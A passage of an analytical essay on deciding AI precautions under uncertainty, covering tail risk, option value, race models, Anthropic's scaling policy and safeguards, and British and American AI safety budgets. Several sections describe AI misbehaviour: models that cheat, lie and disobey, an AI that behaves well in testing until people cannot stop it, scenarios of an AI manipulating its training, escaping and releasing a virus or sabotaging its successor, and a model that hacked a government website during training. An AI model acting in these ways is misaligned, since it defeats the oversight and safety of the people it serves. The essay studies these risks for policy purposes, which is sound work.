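Officials may need only a rough range for the probability. The programme that costs 10 and saves 600 breaks even at a probability of about 1.7%, so an official who can say only that the chance is between 2% and 30% knows enough to fund it. The same official knows enough to reject the pause that costs 500, which would need a chance above 83%.

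Even so, Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to take strong measures when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

An analyst who does use probabilities can safely ignore the least likely outcomes only if outcomes become unlikely faster than they become harmful. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and each disaster ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $100 million to the expected loss, the next adds $10 million and the one after that $1 million, so the analyst can ignore anything larger without missing much.

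If each disaster ten times as large is only five times less likely, successive disasters add $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million to the expected loss. Most of that loss then comes from the disasters the analyst was about to leave out.

Statisticians call a distribution like the second one fat-tailed because the probability of an outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that analysts should expect fat tails whenever they know little about how a system works. Past experience includes few or no extreme events, so it can't show how widely outcomes vary. Analysts who allow for the possibility that outcomes vary more than they seem to will assign a higher probability to extreme ones.

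He took climate change as his example. He used 22 scientific studies to estimate a rough 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but he needed to show only that the chance of such extreme warming was not negligible.

Weitzman then combined fat tails with a standard assumption about wellbeing, that an extra dollar matters more the poorer people are, without limit. Together, these imply that giving up a little consumption today to have slightly more after a catastrophe can be worth an infinite amount. To get a usable answer, he had to set a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation would be, much as governments set a value on a statistical life. The result depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote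 that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical form.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the infinite result needs very strong assumptions. His simplified version starts with the satisfaction that people get from consuming c:

u(c) = c^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

Here α is above 1 and measures how much people dislike risk. As c approaches zero, satisfaction falls without limit. Nordhaus then makes the likelihood of a very low level of consumption proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying likelihood by satisfaction and adding up the results gives a finite expected loss only if

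α < k + 2

The loss is finite if α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite if α is 3.5 and k is 1. A fat tail therefore makes the loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus also thinks the assumption about wellbeing is unrealistic. It implies that people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, however small the chance of impact. Real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it is extremely expensive. He also looked at past collapses in consumption, and their distribution did not seem to have a fat enough tail to produce the infinite result. He still agreed that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal and that analysts must take care to include them.

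His other objection, that Weitzman's theorem does not model policies, matters more for AI. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence, however much they add to the expected loss. Similarly, a small chance of extinction can justify a large AI safety programme only if the programme makes extinction less likely.

Large AI safety budgets can be justified without the infinite result, since Jones's model supports them while treating extinction as a finite loss. Weitzman's argument is still a useful warning against omissions, because an estimate of AI's harms that covered fraud and accidents but not catastrophe could miss most of the expected loss.

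### Precautions have risks too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids everything, including precaution. In his example of new medicines, long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving a drug early and approving it late.

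A precaution can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may make local supplies so expensive that people dig private wells, whose water can contain even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to be a clear guide only because people look at one danger at a time, usually the new or vivid one, and forget what they would lose by avoiding it.

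The best reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes, as Sunstein himself did in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He gave three reasons for treating catastrophes separately: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown.

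This removes most of the contradiction. A slower drug approval or a higher electricity bill does harm, but it isn't a catastrophe, so the narrower principle doesn't forbid a precaution that causes it. Officials still have to weigh that harm against the protection the precaution gives. The contradiction returns only if the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe, as some critics believe AI restrictions could.

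### Resilience, narrow rules or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They reject using catastrophe probabilities in policy because forecasters have neither past cases nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

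Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Many of the measures they propose would help whether or not AI proves hard to control. These include research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies, though the policies do cost something, like the programme that costs 10 in the worked example.

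"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper argues that such limits are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. It also argues that limits would leave many businesses dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. Finally, it argues that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they cannot reasonably reject, and that a disputed forecast does not provide one.

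They recommend promoting competition and open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice is hard to separate from a judgement about probability. They call their picture of the future the median outcome, and Weitzman's argument shows why planning for the median can be a mistake. Their best defence is that restrictions could also make catastrophes more likely, so the worst cases don't all favour restriction.

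Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at OpenAI and Harvard, takes the danger of losing control more seriously but is also wary of broad restrictions. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he wants safety rules to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He worries that wider controls would leave the best AI with a few people, who could use it to take power.

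To guard against biological weapons, for example, he supports making models refuse dangerous requests, but mainly to gain time, since freely available models will eventually have the same knowledge. He thinks governments should use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and prepare vaccines. In cybersecurity, where he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, he puts at least as much weight on getting good tools to defenders as on blocking attackers.

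Barak's confidence about loss of control depends on what he calls bounded misalignment. Current models cheat, lie and disobey, but he believes their failures still relate to the task they were given. A model might follow an instruction literally and ignore its purpose. He sees little sign that models pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If that is right, developers can use one AI to monitor another without the two conspiring, and adding more monitors will catch more failures.

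Researchers who expect loss of control think developers cannot count on this. A capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well during testing and wait until people could no longer stop it. Passing a test would then be weak evidence of safety, and there might be no chance to correct the mistake. As Barak retells it, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that manipulates its own training, escapes and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it more computing power. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Barak finds more realistic, each generation of AI helps to build the next, until one deliberately makes its successor even less trustworthy.

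On this view, controls have to come before anyone has observed the harm, and they may have to include a pause. The worked example seems to count against a pause only because it assumes that a pause and a cheap programme work equally well. Suppose instead that the catastrophe would cost 10,000, that the programme would do nothing to prevent it, and that a pause costing 800 would prevent it completely. The pause then passes both maximin and minimax regret, and on expected value it is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 8%.

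### The facts they disagree about

Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore use the same decision rule and reach different answers, because they put different facts into it.

Opinions differ on whether a pause in AI development would work. Barak lists ways it might fail. Inspectors could find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. If the pause stopped new models but not sales of existing ones, companies might compete even harder for customers before it ended. He still thinks a verified pause should be an option, and that the strongest reason for one is to give safety research time to catch up. How much that time is worth depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured.

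They also disagree about whether restriction must concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as nearly unavoidable. Barak expected a pause to concentrate power too, but was surprised to find that a plan from the AI Futures Project combined a pause with complete transparency about research and wide access to AI. If such a plan is workable, one of the main objections to a pause is much weaker.

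Another disagreement concerns speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they expect businesses and public services to adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give governments years to adapt. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous steps happen inside an AI company, where models build other models, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay them.

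The most important disagreement is about whether there would be warning signs before a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and resorts to theft. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Barak also expects warning signs, provided that developers monitor models throughout training. He points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, using reasoning so long that even a summary filled 125 pages. He argues that such a model can clearly carry out a long plan, yet models of this ability don't appear to be scheming.

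Someone who expects deception can reply that a good schemer would look the same. Barak concedes that testing for scheming will get harder as models get better at recognising their situation. Even a visible failure can be ambiguous. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website during training may have been pursuing its assigned task too eagerly, which would fit Barak's account, or it may have had some other aim. Neither side could count the incident as evidence until investigators established which.

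Narrow rules for measurable risks are sensible when a danger causes small failures first, because regulators can tighten the rules as evidence comes in. If the first clear measurement is the catastrophe itself, regulators will have the evidence too late to prevent it.

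## When to act: waiting, thresholds and provisional safeguards

A government considering a precaution can usually wait a year and see what researchers find, or act now and drop the measure later. The better choice depends largely on which mistakes the government can undo.

### Option value

Keeping a choice open until more is known has a value, called option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic account in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which deals with the development of wild land. A developer who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can turn a building site back into wilderness. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they should be slower to build than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even if they don't mind risk.

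The same reasoning can favour delaying a technology. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do permanent damage worth 300 if it isn't, and the chance that it isn't is 20%. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which is better than never adopting it. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefits by only 10 and would reveal whether the technology is safe. A country that waits can adopt the technology only if it proves safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

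Waiting is better here because the country learns something during the year and because the damage is permanent. If the country learned nothing, it would face the same gamble a year later with smaller benefits. The gamble would then be worth only 12, and the country should have adopted the technology at once. If it could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 10, adopting now would be worth 78, which is better than waiting.

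Option value can also favour delaying the precaution. Suppose a hazard has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 100. A precaution that prevents the whole loss costs an unrecoverable 30. Taking it now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. If the truth will come out in a year, and only 10 of the loss would occur before then, waiting and taking the precaution only if the hazard is real is worth 0.5 × (90 − 30) = 30. The government should wait, although the precaution passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today.

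The answer changes again if the precaution is easy to reverse. If the government could cancel it after a year and recover 25 of the 30, acting now would be worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 5 = 32.5, slightly more than waiting. This is the best argument for provisional safeguards, which protect people while the facts are unclear and cost little if the danger proves unfounded. The argument depends on the government actually cancelling the safeguard in that case.

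Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman treat adoption as a matter of degree in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a technology such as generative AI raises productivity in many sectors but may be open to disastrous misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, because sectors that haven't yet adopted it escape the damage if it proves dangerous. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear the full damage will adopt it too quickly.

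People also learn about a technology's dangers by using it, so a country that delayed its use in every sector might learn very little. That is a reason to start using it in sectors where mistakes do little harm.

### Waiting in a race

If a company waits, a rival may make the choice for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both players.

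In a simplified example, winning is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing and deploying subtracts 10. Whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from each player's payoff. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Both are bad, but deploying is better by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the results would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying would still be better by 70, because each player faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

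The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect players' decisions to deploy, because they face it whether or not they deploy. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that smaller, earlier disasters would not stop the race.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. In the simplified example, waiting is the better choice if the chance of that is below 65%, because restraint might then prevent the catastrophe altogether. An agreement that each side could verify would therefore change the result, and so would a mere belief that the other side was likely to hold back. A worse catastrophe would also make waiting more attractive.

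Tan proposes two other remedies: making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and sharing the prize so that second place is worth something. He accepts that nobody could collect damages after an extinction. But he argues that liability would still deter people, because a failure that might end the world might instead cause a smaller disaster, and courts could then make the developer pay.

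### The break-even probability

A decision-maker who can't learn more by waiting still has to judge whether a danger is likely enough to act on. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avoid if the hazard struck, and p the probability that it strikes. On average the precaution saves p × L, so it is worth taking when

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability:

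p > C / L

The safety programme in the earlier comparison with a pause cost 10 and cut the loss from 1,000 to 400, so its break-even probability is 10 / 600, or about 1.7%.

If 60 countries each face a separate hazard with exactly that probability, and each spends 10 on a programme, they spend 600 in total. On average, one country is hit and its programme saves 600, so the spending just breaks even. At the threshold, then, about 59 of every 60 justified precautions are followed by no harm. The programme in the country that is hit may not look like a success either, because that country still loses 400.

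A government that took one such precaution a year would have about an 85% chance of going a decade without seeing any of the harms it had paid to reduce. It would have to take 42 precautions before it was more likely than not to have seen at least one of those harms.

The more likely the danger, the smaller the share of precautions followed by no harm. At a probability of 10%, nine in ten precautions are still followed by no harm, yet each is worth six times its cost. When precautions are cheap and the possible losses are large, a good policy produces a long run of apparent false alarms. A bad policy can produce the same record because, as with the 2% and 0.2% hazards earlier, years without harm are little evidence of how large the danger was.

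Officials can apply the same test to a safeguard that is already running by comparing its cost over the next year with the loss it would prevent in that year. They should end the safeguard when the probability of that loss falls below the break-even point. AI developers mostly avoid stating such probabilities and instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards.

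### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), that became stricter as models became more capable. One threshold for moving from ASL-2 to ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

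In October 2024 Anthropic changed how it would apply the thresholds. It would have to make a case that a model was well short of the threshold, rather than rely on tests specified in advance. If it couldn't make that case, the stronger safeguards would apply, even without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

That rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, although it had improved at tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Opus 4 was clearly better still. It did well on tasks about acquiring viruses, gave more worrying answers when experts probed it, and was better at using tools. Some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested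 before.

The tests mainly showed that Opus 4 was better than its predecessor at tasks related to building a weapon, and none of them showed that a novice could build one with the model's help. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether ASL-3 was necessary but could not rule it out. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 and judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the ASL-3 threshold.

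Anthropic said that acting early also let it develop and test the safeguards before it needed them. That is a good use of a provisional measure, since a developer that waited for proof would be trying out its first filters on a model it already knew to be dangerous.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote a list of forbidden, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. The company was less concerned about single facts getting through, because experts had advised that someone making a weapon would mostly need help over a long period.

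No filter stops everything, so the company also used slower systems to detect misuse afterwards and offered outsiders rewards for reporting jailbreaks. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new attack. It could also exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking.

ASL-3 included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. Because the weights are very large, limits on outgoing data meant that a thief would need a long time to copy them, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

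These controls were not meant to stop the most capable state hackers or sophisticated insiders. The company had widened the exemption for insiders on 14 May, the month it activated ASL-3. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees who might steal one added little to it. The argument is plausible, but the company loosened the standard just before it had to meet it, so it should expect some suspicion.

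### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% that it had expected ASL-3 to need. It gave no figures for the other main burdens. It called the extra computing "moderate" and wrote that wrongly blocked requests were inevitable but should affect only a narrow range of use.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computing. This design used a fortieth of the computing of a full classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05%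 of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000.

Those are researchers' measurements of their own systems, but they suggest that the burden fell greatly in a year. They are also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. If one request in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were refused.

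The burden on biologists appears to have remained substantial. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an autumn 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the costly choices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed in defence of the company's record. The summary includes "crazy aggressive bio filtering" and the delayed release of Mythos.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had previously missed, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Even if nobody misused a model during those months, that would be weak evidence that the classifiers were unnecessary.

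### The 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as Version 3.0. It counted ASL-3 as a success, saying that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards at reasonable cost and that other developers had adopted similar frameworks (Anthropic, 2026).

The company had been wrong about how clear the thresholds would be. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

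Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together. But an uncertain result persuaded few people, and Anthropic found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also looked impossible for one company to achieve the strictest future safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that no one could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

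The table compares the old policy with the new one, drawing on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Commitments to delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state hackers | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
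| AI that automates research | The company must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | The company pursues published safety goals; a strong safety argument is recommended for the whole industry |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |

To make up for the dropped commitments, the company promised a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on.

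Anthropic's old promise to pause was never absolute. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They still think that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn heavy criticism, and an actual pause would have convincingly signalled danger. Admitting to high risk in a report while justifying release will draw much less attention.

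Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, was harsher. He listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting the company, because the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control.

Anthropic's defence is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept this and add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive duties or a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

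An empty promise is worth little, but the old policy set a fixed standard, so outsiders could have noticed if the company broke it. The new policy relies on the company's own account of the risk, so it is a good replacement only if someone independent can check that account.

### A threshold that Anthropic crossed by forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the fourth revision since February and keeps the main structure of Version 3.0. The company now states explicitly that it may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. It has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, the power to demand an external review. The trust had not used that power for the August risk report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

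External review is otherwise compulsory only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since February. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

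Anthropic sought outside reviews before it had to. In its February report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

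In METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

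Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 3%, so a rule that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 leaves the answer to judgement. The public is also poorly placed to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The reviewers did avoid one obvious conflict of interest, since METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

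On 10 November, the company announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. In the explanation Zinner quotes, it said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. In an earlier version of the filing, it had admitted to noticing a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

Using a forecast makes sense here because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research is done, and waiting for them would use up the time in which a precaution could help. But outsiders can examine past results, not forecasts that the company keeps private. It is also unclear what the announcement requires. The company did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold, so the rule on external review might not yet apply to any model in use.

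Three weeks later the company did slow down, putting off the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. That suggests staff used the time well, although the count doesn't show how dangerous the problems were.

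In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" because rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. Tan's model does not allow for this. But a six-week delay is only weak evidence against the model, because a company with a lead may be able to wait that long without losing it. The 14-day wait fits the model better, because Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and the company adopted a much shorter period on its own.

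### What would justify relaxing a safeguard

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, it wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It named no test result that would settle the question and set no date for deciding. In Version 3.0, Anthropic made the provisional safeguards a permanent minimum by promising to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, though it conceded that it still couldn't say whether the risk was high.

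Keeping the safeguard may well be the right decision. Later models are more capable, and the classifiers have become much cheaper. If the cost of a precaution falls from 10 to 1 while the loss it avoids stays at 600, the break-even probability falls from 1.7% to 0.17%, so dropping the precaution requires stronger evidence.

The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, some with an unguarded model and some with only the internet. If the model made little difference, the case for guarding it would be weak. Such trials are too slow to judge the newest model, but one could still clear Opus 4, which doesn't change while researchers study it. The researchers would have to leave a margin for tools and prompts that might improve its performance later, and few customers might still want the model when the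 trial ended.

Changes outside Claude could matter as much. Blocking attackers on Claude would prevent less harm if they could get the same help from a model anyone can download, or if the DNA screening that Barak recommends stopped attacks that got past the filters.

The conditions that developers have stated in advance mostly concern their competitors. A competitor's recklessness may be a reason to keep up, but it is not evidence that the danger has shrunk. Anthropic's old footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic promises that, if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer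 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic has shown that it can set a specific test in advance. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the method of comparison and a deadline of 1 January 2027, and reports that the company judged the goal met on 6 October 2026. A similar rule for ASL-3 would name a trial, the largest improvement in novices' success that the company would accept, and the date by which it would remove the filters from Opus 4 if the measured improvement was below that limit.

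## How governments pay for AI safety

A public AI safety programme lasts only as long as a finance ministry and a legislature fund it, whereas Anthropic can keep or drop one of its safeguards largely as it chooses. The terms of public funding affect whom a programme can hire, how freely it can report and how easily anyone can close it.

### AISI's budget, year by year

Britain began spending on frontier AI safety in April 2023, when the government promised an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until July 2026 and published its planned budget for each year. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years.

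The £66 million a year that Mint's column quoted for AISI is right for one year only. Funding for the following four years totals £240 million, or £60 million a year, which is 9% less than AISI was getting when the sum was announced. Ministers announced it in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for a national AI plan that Civil Service World described, and again in October. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. Because the £60 million doesn't rise with prices, inflation of 2% a year would reduce what it buys by about another 6% by 2029/30.

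The extra £120 million from October 2026 more than makes up for that. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, although it did for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. If AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget rises to £100 million a year. If it spends everything in one year, its budget rises to £180 million and then falls back to £60 million, which would be a poor way to build up a staff. Either way, the planned total up to 2030 grows by half, from £240 million to £360 million. Adding up the announcements would give £600 million, because the £240 million would be counted twice.

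These are small sums for a government. In 2026/27 DSIT planned to spend more than twice as much on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for measuring quantities such as weight and time. Jones thought it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP on reducing AI's existential risk. In Britain that would be roughly £10 billion a year, or 100 times AISI's budget if that budget were £100 million.

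### What the £415 million contains

*Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, gives a figure of more than £415 million for AI security, which is the sum of the first four items below. The other two items, which Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* for the newspaper City AM, bring the total to £479 million.

| Item | Public money | What it pays for |
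|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A laboratory (£100m), plus surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weak points in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | AI agents that help defend against cyber attacks |
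| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitoring rogue AI agents and responding to incidents |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools, local authorities and others |

The Budget passage in Professional Security puts funding for cyber defences at £154 million, which equals the combined funding for the vulnerability centre, the Cyber Shield and public services. Only a quarter of the £479 million goes to the body that tests frontier models. Much of the rest would be useful even if AI stopped improving, since hospitals already face hackers and new diseases emerge without AI.

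Some press reports put the whole AI package at more than £600 million and others at more than £700 million, mainly because they count different items. Both totals include money for British AI companies and local projects. The items with a fixed total in the Treasury's announcement before the Budget add up to £621 million. techUK's list after the Budget also includes a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and another £20 million for government purchases of research, which brings the total to about £701 million.

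The biosecurity laboratory's funding is the easiest to misread, because only £100 million of the £300 million total is public money and the rest is model credits from two AI companies. The headline of Paul's LBC story, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, gives only the total. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, from the Cabinet Office, also gives the split.

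It is harder to tell how much of the package is new. techUK counts the money for AI security and cyber defence as new but says the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology. Some of the projects are also older than the Budget. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Security Centre had announced the Cyber Shield in May, so only the £60 million was new in October.

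### CAISI and other public bodies

America's testing centre, CAISI, has far less money than AISI. For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, Congress directed CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to spend "up to" $10 million on AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts CAISI's funding at $11 million. AISI's £60 million, or about $80 million, is seven or eight times as much.

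Congress used the words "up to" to set a maximum for CAISI's funding, but in the same passage it set a minimum for NIST's wider work, requiring the agency to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement.

The White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $17 million, to $28 million, for fiscal year 2027. It also asked for deep cuts to the rest of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, whose laboratory programmes as a whole would lose $115 million. If CAISI depends on NIST for specialists and equipment, those cuts could offset some of the benefit of its increase.

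Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than even the US CAISI gets. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to compare because it enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its costs therefore include legal and supervisory work that AISI and the US CAISI don't do.

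### Annual votes and multi-year settlements

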